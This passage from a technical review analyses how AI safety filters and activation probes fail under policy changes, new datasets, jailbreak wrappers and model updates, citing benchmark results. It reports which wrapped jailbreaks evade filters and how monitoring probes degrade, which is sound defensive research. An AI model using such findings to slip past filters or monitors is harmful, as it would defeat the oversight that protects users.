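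It is harder to establish whether the rule is new. Rijo describes it as a new prohibition, but according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the policy already prohibited networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites, in restrictions scattered across several sections. If so, last year's reviewers would have flagged most of these requests, which makes them new content under an old rule. The reviewers might have disagreed, though, about a network of sites that make true claims about a mattress but hide their common owner.

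Some edits change a policy's wording without changing which content it labels a violation. When Anthropic rewrote its rules on law enforcement in 2025, it stated that the update did not change what was allowed or prohibited. Other edits change only how the company enforces the policy. Rijo notes that Anthropic's policy used to provide for action if the company learned of a violation, and now provides for action if the company suspects one. This is like lowering a filter's threshold, because the company needs less evidence to act but has not redefined a violation.

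OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists four changes made on 20 November 2026. OpenAI calls two of them clarifications and describes a third as incorporating existing principles. The fourth, which requires approval for services that pass on access to its models, has no such description. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also require approval for national security and law enforcement uses. The same text can therefore be allowed from one customer and violating from another, so y_t(x) has a definite value only if x includes the customer's approval status as well as the text.

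The frequency of election-related queries can change while the rules stay fixed. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a one-week sample of 250,000 conversations, about 0.51% of US conversations were specifically about elections or voting. Requests that broke the election rules appeared in about 0.002%, or at most about five conversations. Anthropic expected the share of election-related queries to increase as Election Day approached, and its new policy took effect only after the vote.

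However, more election traffic is not always label shift, which requires the distribution of content within each class to stay the same. If the extra traffic is harmless questions from voters, they become a larger share of allowed content, so p(x|allowed) changes. If it is only fake polling notices, they become a larger share of violating content, so p(x|violating) changes. A surge in one kind of harm is therefore seldom pure label shift for a filter that covers many kinds.

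### Testing filters on the same inputs under different rules

The effect of a real policy change is hard to measure because the traffic usually changes at the same time. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the rule with FlexBench, a test set of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompts with replies. A language model proposed labels, and trained annotators checked and corrected them, placing every item in one of five severity tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. Half of the items are benign, and the rest are split evenly among the other four tiers.

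The test then applies three rules to these items. The strict rule allows only benign items, the moderate rule also allows the low tier, and the loose rule forbids only the high and extreme tiers. Ding and colleagues write the correct label for item x as y_τ(x), where τ is the strictness. The inputs stay the same, so any change in the correct labels is concept shift. Going from the strict rule to the loose one changes the labels of 25% of the items, all from violating to allowed.

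The scores are F1 scores, which combine the true positive rate with precision, here the share of flagged items that are violating. With TP for violations caught, FP for allowed items flagged and FN for violations missed,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

If a filter learned the strict rule perfectly and was then scored against the loose one, it would flag 1,000 of the 2,000 prompts when only 500 were violating, and its F1 would fall from 100% to 66.7%.

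The table gives F1 scores on prompts. "Tuned" means that Ding and colleagues used labelled validation examples to choose a separate threshold for each rule. The last row follows from the proportions of the test set.

| Filter | Strict rule | Moderate rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting, not tuned | 82.55 | 71.36 | 54.75 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose setting, not tuned | 58.02 | 64.65 | 66.74 |
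| Qwen3Guard, tuned | 83.01 | 75.23 | 67.06 |
| BingoGuard, tuned | 81.83 | 72.53 | 68.31 |
| LlamaGuard 3, tuned | 66.67 | 54.00 | 56.63 |
| GPT-5, given each rule in writing | 70.95 | 77.56 | 71.29 |
| Flagging every prompt | 66.67 | 54.55 | 40.00 |

Ding and colleagues report that scores fall from the best rule to the worst by 19.2% of the best score for the tuned Qwen3Guard, 15.7% for BingoGuard (a filter that also grades severity) and over 8% for GPT-5. The scores in the table give a slightly larger fall for BingoGuard, 16.5%.

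Part of the fall would occur even if a filter handled both rules equally well, because F1 tends to fall when violations become rarer. Only 25% of the prompts violate the loose rule, compared with 50% for the strict one. A filter with a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 15% under both rules would have an F1 of 85% on the strict rule and 74% on the loose one. This is a relative fall of 13%, slightly smaller than the falls for Qwen3Guard and BingoGuard.

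The two untuned settings of Qwen3Guard are better evidence that the rule matters, because each scores highest under the rule it resembles. The strict setting's score drops 28 points when the rule changes from strict to loose. The loose setting's score rises almost 9 points with the same change, even though the smaller share of violations should have lowered it.

### Why a new threshold was not enough

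Changing a filter's threshold changes which texts it blocks but not how it ranks them. Most filters learn from labels that mark content as safe or unsafe, so their scores reflect confidence that a text breaks the training policy rather than the severity of the violation. An obvious but mild violation can therefore score higher than a severe but ambiguous one. If filters ranked texts by severity, raising the threshold would be enough to apply a looser rule.

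Suppose a filter scores a crude insult at 0.97 and a vaguely worded request for help with a weapon at 0.80. Under a strict rule that forbids both, a threshold of 0.5 works well. Under a loose rule that allows the insult, no threshold works, because any threshold low enough to catch the weapon request also catches the insult.

An experiment by Ding and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a model on only safe and unsafe labels and tuned its threshold for each rule, which gave an average F1 of 64.31% on prompts. Training the model to give scores from 0 to 100, derived from the same two labels, made almost no difference (64.55%). Supervised training on severity scores raised the average to 77.85%, and further training, which produced their filter FlexGuard, raised it to 81.78%. The severity training also taught the model to reason through a set of written criteria, so the severity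 information may not account for the whole gain.

Tuning the thresholds sometimes worked no better than flagging every prompt. Meta's LlamaGuard 3, for example, scored exactly 66.67% under the strict rule either way. In other cases tuning made results worse, as when it lowered BingoGuard's F1 under the moderate rule from 79.07% to 72.53%. A larger or more representative validation set might have given better thresholds, so the tuned scores may underestimate how well the filters can perform. But better tuning would not correct the order in which a filter ranks the insult and the weapon request.

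FlexBench is also an easy case in one respect, because its three rules differ only in how much severity they allow. Anthropic's policy changes could not be applied with a single threshold, even on a perfect severity score. Its 2025 policy began to allow honest campaigning but still forbade deceptive campaigning, and its 2026 policy added a ban on cruelty to models, which would probably rank low on most severity scales.

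### Harms that filters never learned

FlexBench items belong to familiar categories such as violence and hate. A filter can also fail because its training barely covered a harm. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for such gaps by testing 19 filters on a benchmark drawn from more than 150 policy documents, including platform rules, government regulations and company codes of conduct. (It is unrelated to the PolyGuard filter mentioned earlier.) For each rule, language models wrote examples that broke it and matching examples on the same topic that did not.

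Under Instagram's rules, the filters' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Half of the benchmark's examples violate the rules, so a filter that flagged everything would score 0.667. An average as low as 0.273 means the filters missed most of the identity misrepresentation.

Both categories come from existing platform rules, so identity misrepresentation is not a new harm in the ordinary sense. But distribution shift is a difference between a filter's training and its use, which can arise even if nobody has changed a rule. Whether it is concept shift depends on how the reviewers who labelled the filter's training data treated impersonation. If they flagged it and the filter still misses it, the filter has learned an old concept badly and there is no shift. If they followed a narrower policy and marked impersonation as allowed, using the filter on Instagram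 is concept shift. If they never saw impersonation, we can't tell from their labels how they would have judged it, and the problem is a lack of overlap between the training data and the content on Instagram.

Benchmark scores sometimes favour one of these explanations, though they cannot prove it. OpenAI's older text moderation service and the smaller version of Google's ShieldGemma both scored 0.00 in finance and in law, domains that include insider trading and fabricated evidence. Scores this low suggest that the filters' policies did not cover these subjects at all.

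Meta narrowed such gaps in later versions of LlamaGuard, whose average F1 on Instagram's rules rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth. The score for misinformation rose the most, from 0.045 to 0.692, which looks more like the result of a change in the training policy or data than of better learning from the same examples. From the third version to the fourth, the score for hate speech fell from 0.777 to 0.734. Concept shift cannot explain this loss, because the benchmark's labels were the same for both versions. Kang and colleagues warn that developers who add emerging risks to a filter may weaken it on common ones.

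The right repair depends on how reviewers labelled the neglected harm, which a defender who has the training data can look up. If the data contain no examples of impersonation, for instance, adding 500 labelled ones may be enough. If they already contain 5,000 examples marked as allowed, the same 500 additions would teach the filter that impersonation is a violation about 9% of the time, so the defender also has to find and relabel the old examples.

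### Whether the old labels were simply wrong

One objection to calling newly recognized harms concept shift is that a practice that is harmful today was probably harmful last year, before people recognized it, just as a drug has side effects before a regulator learns about them. On this view, the right label is whether a text is truly harmful, p(y|x) for that label never changed, and the training labels contained errors that someone has now corrected.

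This describes some policy changes well. OpenAI says it often launches a model with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. The risks of a given reply presumably stayed much the same while the company's estimate of them improved.

But a filter has to apply a policy, and a policy depends on how much useful work it would block as well as on estimates of harm. Anthropic relaxed its political rules partly to avoid blocking useful work. Policies can also differ between companies at the same time. OpenAI still forbids political campaigning and lobbying, so the honest leaflet for a school board candidate violates OpenAI's policy but not Anthropic's. One of the companies may be wrong about how much harm leaflets do, but each company's filter should still follow that company's policy.

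A text's harmfulness can probably change over time. For example, fifty fake websites recommending the same vitamin do more damage once chatbots rely on them as sources, even if their text stays the same.

Retraining a filter requires new labels for the same texts whether the old labels were mistaken or merely out of date. The usual methods for finding labelling errors are unlikely to identify these texts. Careless mistakes often show up as disagreement between reviewers, but reviewers who all follow the same old policy agree with one another, and their labels give no sign that the policy will change.

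The distinction does matter for judging past performance. Suppose reviewers recheck 1,000 old items under today's policy and disagree with 60 of the labels. They then check those 60 labels against the policy in force when the items were labeled and find that 20 were wrong even then. The defender should correct these 20 and recalculate the filter's past scores. The other 40 were right at the time, so counting them as errors would make the filter's record look worse than it was and might lead the defender to blame reviewers for a change in policy.

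Outdated labels can also remain useful. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on a moderation dataset from 2022 and adapted one of its current policies to account for changes since then, so that the old labels would still be a fair test. A defender who overwrites labels at every policy change can't run such a test, or reuse the earlier labels if a rule changes back. It is safer to store each label with the policy version the reviewer applied.

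## Cases that fit neither type cleanly

Storing the policy version with each label helps only if someone knows what the label describes. A positive label on a jailbreak prompt may mean that the request is harmful, that the prompt contains a jailbreak technique, or that some model gave a harmful answer. The type of shift can depend on which of these a filter has to predict.

### Harmful intent, jailbreak wrappers and success

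Luo and colleagues use a separate symbol for each meaning. H is 1 if the underlying request is harmful. W is 1 if the prompt has a jailbreak wrapper, text around the request that helps it get past a model's safeguards. Y_m is 1 if the target model m produces a harmful reply.

| Prompt | H | W | Y_m |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to bake bread | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| How to bake bread, inside a role-play wrapper | 0 | 1 | 0 |
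| How to steal a neighbour's post | 1 | 0 | Depends on the model |
| How to steal a neighbour's post, inside a role-play wrapper | 1 | 1 | Depends on the model |

Qwen3Guard's policy mixes H and W. Eight of its nine categories describe harmful content. The ninth, "jailbreak", applies only to prompts and covers explicit attempts to override the model's system prompt. A harmless question about bread would violate the policy if it came with such an attempt.

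If the label is W, a disguised request no longer shares its label with the plain version. The change is still covariate shift, but a tester can't copy labels from plain prompts to disguised ones. New techniques can also cause concept shift. Suppose reviewers used to accept prompts presented as a novelist's research and now count this framing as a jailbreak technique. The same text then has a new label, although the reviewers' view of the underlying request hasn't changed.

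Success differs from the other two meanings more than it may seem to. Luo and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from the public set JailbreakBench and tested each one with and without a wrapper, using the same five families of wrapper for both classes. They ran the prompts on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used LlamaGuard 3 to judge the replies. They also computed a harmfulness score for each prompt from the model's attention, as in their encoding experiment.

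Wrapping raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful reply from 0.05 to 0.27. The score also became worse at detecting harmful intent, with its AUROC falling from 0.936 to 0.803, though it was still far better than guessing.

The score was much worse at predicting whether an attack would succeed. Of the 100 wrapped harmful prompts, 27 succeeded and 73 failed, and the AUROC for telling them apart was 0.220, so failed attacks usually had higher scores than successful ones. This reversal was not due to the wrappers, because the AUROC was even lower for plain harmful prompts, at 0.128, although only five of those succeeded. One plausible explanation is that Llama is most likely to refuse blatant requests, which also get the highest scores.

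The reversal affects which attacks a filter blocks. Luo and colleagues set a threshold that flagged 5.7% of harmless prompts and blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones. Blocking prompts at random, with the same number of false alarms, would have stopped one or two successful attacks. But anyone who had validated the score on harmful intent and expected it to stop successful attacks would have found that it missed most of them.

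If the label records whether a jailbreak succeeds, it also depends on the target model. The same 100 wrapped prompts succeeded 27 times on Llama, 70 times on Mistral and 10 times on Qwen. A company that replaced Llama with Mistral would therefore change the correct label of at least 43 of these prompts. This is concept shift by definition, so concept shift can occur without a change in policy or any new prompts.

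Even for one model, the number of successes depends on which judge is used. LlamaGuard 3 counted 27 successes among the Llama replies, while Qwen3-14B counted 14, all among those 27. Luo and colleagues did not have humans audit the outcomes, and agreement among their three automated judges was low.

Including the target model in the input is one way to restore a fixed label. If x is a prompt together with the model that receives it, and the judge and settings stay the same, each pair keeps its probability of success. Replacing the model then changes only p(x), so it is covariate shift. This makes the classification tidier but doesn't save the defender any work. The training data contain no pairs with the new model, so the overlap condition fails, as it does for a new cipher.

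A filter that reads the reply as well as the prompt avoids most of this difficulty. The policy determines whether a given reply to a given prompt is harmful, regardless of which model wrote it. Replacing the model changes how often each kind of reply occurs, which is covariate shift. For a filter that predicts from the prompt alone whether a jailbreak will succeed, the same replacement can be concept shift.

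Luo and colleagues used the same internal features to train a classifier on outcomes, so that it predicts from the prompt whether an attack will succeed. Its AUROC was 0.930 on wrapped harmful prompts, 0.875 on families of wrapper it had not seen, and 0.725 on a separate collection of jailbreaks. But such a classifier needs new outcome labels for every target model, and it is designed to give low scores to attacks that fail, even though people can retry them. An attack that tries many variations of a prompt raised Llama's rate of harmful replies from 10% to 94% when measured with LlamaGuard, or from 4% to 26% when measured with Qwen3.

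Harmful intent is therefore usually the better label for a prompt filter. The difficulty here comes from leaving the label, y, undefined. Once the defender defines it, the categories of covariate shift and concept shift are adequate.

### New datasets with new labelling rules

Researchers often test a filter on a dataset from another source and treat any drop in performance as a failure to generalize. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how large this drop can be. Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious, and trained activation probes, which are simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input.

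The ordinary way to test such a classifier is to mix all the datasets, train on part of the mixture and test on the rest. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, which trains on all but one dataset, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. For this test, Fomin merged a very small dataset with a similar larger one, leaving 17. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 on the ordinary test and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Across four models, the ordinary test overstated AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. For six datasets with official test sets, the gap in accuracy ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points.

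Part of the problem may be that a dataset's style reveals its labels. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier that recognizes a prompt's source can often get the label right without detecting any harm. A classifier could identify the source from the same activations 89% of the time. But removing 14 features that seemed to be shortcuts of this kind lowered AUROC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that these features caused the gap.

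Another possible cause is that "malicious" means different things in different datasets. AdvBench consists of direct harmful requests with no wrapper. Mosscap consists of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password, and these would break few content policies. In Fomin's comparison, LlamaGuard flagged 97.4% of the AdvBench requests but only 15.2% of the Mosscap attempts. PromptGuard 2, which Meta built to detect attacks on a model's instructions, flagged 36.7% of the AdvBench requests and 100% of the Mosscap attempts. Each filter may have applied its own definition of "malicious" quite well to data labelled under a different one.

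Rules don't explain every result, though. AdvBench and HarmBench both collect harmful requests, but the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when each was left out of training. The gap looks more like a difference in the inputs, since HarmBench includes requests with extra context. On InjecAgent, a set of malicious instructions hidden in the output of software tools, a probe caught 98.9% with a Llama model's activations and 0% with a small Qwen model's. The texts and labels were the same, so the difference must come from the representation or from how the probe used it.

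Qwen Team's results provide more direct evidence about rules. Qwen3Guard labels content as safe, controversial or unsafe. Controversial content counts as unsafe in its strict setting and safe in its loose one. The table gives the largest version's F1 scores on the same prompts at both settings.

| Test set | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
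| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |

The strict setting does much better on Aegis and much worse on the other two test sets, which suggests that the reviewers who labelled Aegis used a different threshold for calling a prompt unsafe. This may not explain the whole reversal, because the share of unsafe prompts also affects F1 and may differ between the test sets. But a researcher who trained a filter on Aegis and tested it on ToxicChat would be measuring the change in labelling rules along with any change in how the prompts are worded.

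### Splitting a loss between inputs and rules

To separate the two causes, a defender needs to know how the filter does on the new texts under the old rule. Suppose that a filter is right on 95% of its old data and on 70% of a new dataset, using the labels that came with each. Reviewers then relabel the new dataset under the old rule, and the filter turns out to be right on 85% of it. The drop from 95% to 85% comes from the inputs, because the rule has stayed the same. The drop from 85% to 70% comes from the rule, because the texts have stayed the same. Writing A(texts, rule) for accuracy, the calculation is

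A(old, old) − A(new, new) = [A(old, old) − A(new, old)] + [A(new, old) − A(new, new)]

25 points = 10 points from inputs + 15 points from the rule

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses the same order for prediction models in general, first changing the inputs and then the relation between inputs and outcomes.

The opposite order can give a different answer. Suppose the new rule forbids attempts to extract passwords, which make up 5% of the old data and 15% of the new. The old rule allowed them, and so does the filter. Relabelling the old data under the new rule lowers the filter's accuracy from 95% to 90%. In this order, the rule change accounts for 5 points of the loss and the change in inputs for the remaining 20.

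Both calculations are correct. They differ in where they count the 10 points that exist only because the rule changed and the affected texts also became more common. Reporting three separate amounts is clearer, with 10 points from the inputs alone, 5 from the rule alone and 10 from the combination. However the defender divides the 15 points that involve the rule change, relabelling is the right response to them, because the filter is applying an outdated rule to the affected texts.

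*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares the old and new labels on a shared distribution of inputs, which avoids having to choose whether to measure the input change or the label change first. Any performance loss from moving between this shared distribution and either dataset counts as input shift. The method works best when the datasets have a lot in common, but ordinary chat and password extraction may share almost no inputs on which to compare labels.

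Filters have an advantage over many other prediction systems because reviewers can apply last year's written policy to this year's prompts. A hospital, for example, cannot observe how this year's patients would have fared last year. Relabelling a random sample of 400 of the new texts would be enough to estimate the 85% figure to within about 3.5 points, apart from any mistakes by the reviewers. Relabelling is much harder if the old rule exists only as a set of labels, because reviewers then have to guess what the rule was.

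Researchers already do some of this relabelling for other reasons. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combines nine safety datasets and relabels all the data, because translating the old labels into a common set of categories introduced mismatches and noise. Several language models voted on each label, and human annotators settled disputes. *Omni-UBench* (2026) reports that label standards vary substantially between datasets, and uses models and people to relabel samples whose labels are missing, conflicting or too broad. When every dataset follows the same labelling rule, any remaining drop in a filter's performance from one dataset to another comes from the inputs or from labelling errors.

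*PolyGuard* (2025), which introduced the filter of that name, uses GPT-4o to label some of its test prompts twice, once with the instructions for LlamaGuard 3 and once with those for an early version of Aegis. Any difference between a filter's scores on the two sets of labels is due entirely to the labels, because the prompts are identical.

Fomin's evaluation has no second set of labels of this kind, so its 8.4-point gap for Llama cannot be divided between the two types of shift. The gap is good evidence that ordinary tests overstate how well a filter will do on a new dataset, but much weaker evidence about how well the filter handles new wording under a fixed policy.

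*Machine Learning Q and AI* calls a joint change in inputs and labeling rule "domain shift" and gives the example of spam, where new phishing schemes may appear while the definition of spam also changes. The name is convenient, but it doesn't separate the loss that better coverage of inputs could recover from the loss that requires new labels. Covariate shift and concept shift already describe these parts, as long as the defender records which rule produced each set of labels.

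### When the model under a filter changes

An activation probe reads the activations of a language model, usually the one it protects. It needs little extra compute because the model computes those activations anyway. But when a developer updates the model, the probe receives different activations for the same text. Filters that read text directly don't have this problem unless someone updates the filter itself.

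In the earlier notation, the representation z = φ(x) becomes φ′(x). The texts, their frequencies and the policy can all stay the same, so there is no distribution shift in x and y. In the unreadable-prompt example, by contrast, the traffic changed while the filter's representation stayed the same.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this kind of change. They turned 10,000 online comments into embeddings (lists of numbers taken from a language model's activations) and trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from the embeddings. They then disturbed the embeddings of the test comments without changing the classifier. Its AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

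The classifier's mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. Random noise can push a score well past the decision boundary, so the classifier can be wrong with high confidence. A defender who monitored only mean confidence might therefore miss a complete failure.

The simulation is a poor guide to how often real updates cause such failures. In its Gaussian version, a disturbance of size 0.02 turns an embedding by roughly 31°, though Sahoo and colleagues describe it as a change of about 1°. Their figure would be right for a movement of 0.02 in a single direction, since each embedding has length 1. But the Gaussian version adds independent noise of that size to each of the 896 coordinates, so the total length of the noise is about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6.

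They also report a collapse when they moved all the embeddings in the same direction. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, because adding the same vector to every embedding changes every score by nearly the same amount and should barely affect the ranking. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently and that nobody knows how large the changes are in production.

Real updates can change activations a lot without making a probe much less accurate. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to later models built from them. Some successors were chat models, and others were distilled, meaning they had learned from a stronger model's written reasoning. Distillation rotated the activations for individual prompts by about 16° to 38°, as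 much as the Gaussian noise in the simulation. But across all the successors, AUROC changed by only −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from outside the training set.

The difference probably arises because an update moves the representations of similar prompts in similar ways, while random noise moves each one independently. A linear probe also responds only to movement along one direction, so an update can change the rest of the representation without affecting the score.

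Other updates do more damage. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes for four safety tasks and then updated the models they monitored. Storing a model's weights at lower precision reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43% to 54%. By task, drops of this size occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmful requests and 8% for a task built from XSTest. Tsatsos also trained probes on XSTest, which may partly explain why they held up so well. Training new probes on the updated activations recovered most of Duan's loss in AUROC, so the models still contained the relevant information in a form that the old probes could not detect.

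A probe can stop working at its old threshold even when its AUROC is stable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept them through 16 updates between publicly released models. In 11 of 18 tests, the false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when an instruction-tuned version of Mistral replaced the base model, although AUROC fell by only 0.0058.

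A later Mistral update had the opposite effect. The probe's true positive rate fell from 0.738 to 0.365, while its AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. A defender who checked only AUROC would not have noticed either problem.

If the representation z counts as the input, a model update can formally be concept shift, because p(y|z) may change. But the usual repair for concept shift, having people replace outdated labels, is unnecessary here. The stored labels are all still correct, so the defender can immediately get labelled examples of the new activations by running the old texts through the new model.

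Shire and Kim tested a simple repair that relies on this. They ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and used the scores to choose a new threshold. In all nine tests, this brought the average false positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The repair required no new labels, but it cannot improve a ranking that the update has damaged, so some probes will still need retraining.

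Another repair converts the new activations back into the form the probe was trained on. Duan found that a conversion learned from unlabelled texts repaired all 111 damaged cases in one set of tests, counting a case as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70. That standard can be too lenient. In all of Shire and Kim's tests, one type of conversion preserved AUROC but left the false positive rate too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5, so the defender would also have to reset the threshold.

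Model updates therefore justify a third category, whereas unclear labels and new datasets only require a better account of x and y. A suitable name for this category is "measurement shift", which *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (2021) uses for changes in images such as blur or brightness. The paper corrects for these changes by adjusting the early layers of a network until they extract the same features as before. The name fits model updates because, for an activation probe, the language model is the instrument that measures the text.

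The category covers only the part of a change that comes from the instrument. Shire and Kim left successive versions of LlamaGuard out of their main comparison because Meta had changed the harm categories as well as the model. Rerunning old examples through a new version would show how the model's representation of them had changed, but some would still have labels based on the old categories.

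## What the type of shift has predicted in other machine learning

Knowing the type of a shift helps a defender only if it narrows the choice of repairs. Researchers have tested whether it does in other areas of machine learning, mostly with image classifiers. The type has predicted fairly well which part of a model to change, but poorly which training method will work best.

### Which part of a network to retrain

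In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022), Lee, Chen and colleagues trained image classifiers on one dataset and then fine-tuned them on a small labelled sample of changed data. They retrained one block of layers at a time and left the rest unchanged, whereas engineers usually fine-tune the whole network or its last few layers. The early blocks process local details of the image, and the last layer converts the final features into a label.

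The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on the changed data, in per cent.

| Dataset | What changed | No retraining | Whole network | Best single part | Which part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C | Image quality | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | First block |
| ImageNet-C | Image quality | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | First block |
| Living-17 | Subtypes within each class | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | A middle block |
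| Entity-30 | Subtypes within each class | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | A middle block |
| CIFAR-Flip | The labels | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | Last layer |
| Waterbirds | How often each bird appears with each background | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | Last layer |
| CelebA | How often hair colour goes with gender | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | Last layer |

CIFAR-C is a covariate shift, because a blurred photo of a frog is still a photo of a frog. CIFAR-Flip is a pure concept shift, because the images stay the same but the labels are reversed, so class 0 becomes class 9, class 1 becomes class 8, and so on. The best repairs for the two shifts were at opposite ends of the network.

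Lee and colleagues explain this with the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the process producing the data consists of separate modules that do not influence one another. For example, the camera has no effect on which animals people call frogs. A classifier in effect reverses this process by going from image to label, so if a shift changes only one module, only the matching part of the classifier should need to change. Retraining the whole classifier on a small sample risks overwriting parts that were already right.

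They prove a version of this for a two-layer network, f(x) = v · φ(Bx), where B holds the weights of the first layer, v holds those of the last, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a disturbance multiplies every input by an invertible matrix A but leaves the right answers alone. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ cancels it exactly:

v · φ(BA⁻¹Ax) = v · φ(Bx)

If instead the inputs stay the same and a new rule multiplies every right answer by t, replacing v with tv fixes the network. Changing the wrong layer can fail. For example, if every weight in v is positive, the network never outputs a negative number, so no change to B can give the right answers for t = −1.

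Retraining only the right part of the network helped most on CIFAR-Flip, where it beat retraining the whole network by 7.9 points. The gains elsewhere ranged from 0.4 to 4.0 points, and on CIFAR-C the gain shrank as the labelled sample grew. Lee and colleagues also tried a method that weights layers by the size of their gradients and needs no knowledge of the shift. It came close to the best block on CIFAR-C, with 81.4%, but fell further short on CIFAR-Flip, with 87.7%.

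But CIFAR-Flip is an unusually easy concept shift, because the last layer only has to reorder its ten outputs. A new safety policy relabels some texts and not others, so a filter's last layer can apply the policy only if the filter's features already distinguish the two groups. For example, a ban on imitating living poets requires features that separate living poets from dead ones.

Waterbirds and CelebA fit the two types less well. Most waterbirds in the Waterbirds training photos appear against water, while the changed data contain every combination of bird and background equally often. A duck in a forest is still a waterbird, so p(y|x) has not changed and this is covariate shift. Yet the best repair was to the last layer, probably because the network already had features for both the bird and the background, and its last layer relied too much on the background. The best place to repair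 a network therefore depends on what it learned as well as on how the data changed.

In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) replicated part of the pattern in five models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They retrained one region of each model at a time and measured how far its weights moved. Changes in appearance moved the vision encoder's weights most, and reworded instructions moved the language model's weights most, in all five models and on two benchmarks.

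Using this to repair a model was harder. When several changes came at once, putting the whole retraining budget into the region that moved most gave the largest model a success rate of 56.1%, compared with 62.4% from spreading the budget evenly. Dividing the budget according to each region's estimated need gave 73.4%. Those estimates came from ten unlabelled observations and did not require identifying the type of shift.

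None of these changes altered the robot's task, so the experiments did not test a new rule. Rewording is the change most like a jailbreak. For reworded instructions on a physical robot, the method put its added capacity in the late layers of the language model. The robot then succeeded in 21 of 30 trials, compared with 22 after full retraining and 7 after spreading about the same small amount of capacity evenly. The layers that need repair after a change of wording may therefore be much deeper in a language model than the first block of an image classifier.

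*Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) gives a reason for caution about all such results. It compares all 35 ways of retraining three of an image classifier's seven layer groups to correct its errors. Layers with large gradients were good targets but not the best, while retraining the lowest-ranked layers added 13 to 20 errors overall. An earlier version, which lacked this comparison, presented the gradients as a way to select which layers to repair. Lee and colleagues compared every block, but not every combination of blocks.

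### Comparing many methods

A defender also has to choose a training method, such as generating more varied examples or giving rare ones more weight. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) compared 19 methods on six image datasets and three kinds of shift, training more than 85,000 models. No method was always best. Adding images from a learned generator helped most when a misleading feature was correlated with the label in training. Pretraining on a large image collection helped most when some kinds of image were rare in the training data. Pretraining was also among the best methods overall when some kinds were missing from the training data, but not on the two real-world datasets.

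Even the same type of shift in the same dataset could be hard or trivial. In a set of simple coloured shapes, every method generalized perfectly to unfamiliar shapes when the task was to name the colour, but not to unfamiliar colours when the task was to name the shape. Wiles and colleagues concluded that nobody can choose the best method in advance from the dataset alone. They still recommended using any available knowledge of the shift.

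Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Change is Hard*, 2023) found a clearer pattern when they tested 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data, training more than 10,000 models. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group of examples it handles worst. In one experiment, they rebalanced the training data either for the part of the network that extracts features or for the final classifier. The table shows the effect in percentage points, compared with ordinary training.

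| Change between training and use | Rebalancing for the features | Rebalancing for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading feature stops going with the label | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| A rare label becomes common | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| A rare kind of input becomes common | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| A kind of input appears for the first time | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The type of shift predicts which repair helps here. But neither repair helped much in the last two rows, which most resemble jailbreaks in rare or new wording.

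*OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2024) partly overturned the conclusion that nobody can choose a method in advance. Jiang and Teney built hundreds of datasets with known amounts of each shift and recorded how well five training methods did on each. They used these results to train a selector that picks a method for a new dataset before any model is trained on it. On tasks built from online comments, always using the method with the best record gave a worst-group error of 62.7%. The selector reduced this to 55.8%, not far from the 53.7% that a perfect choice would give.

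Measurements of the shift explain only part of that gain. A simpler selector that received trivial properties of each dataset, but no measure of shift, already reached 57.2%. The full selector's learned rules also depended on the severity of the shift and the amount of data. For instance, discarding surplus examples from common groups worked well for severe shifts, but only if the dataset was not too small. Jiang and Teney created these shifts by resampling existing datasets and list tests on real-world tasks as a next step.

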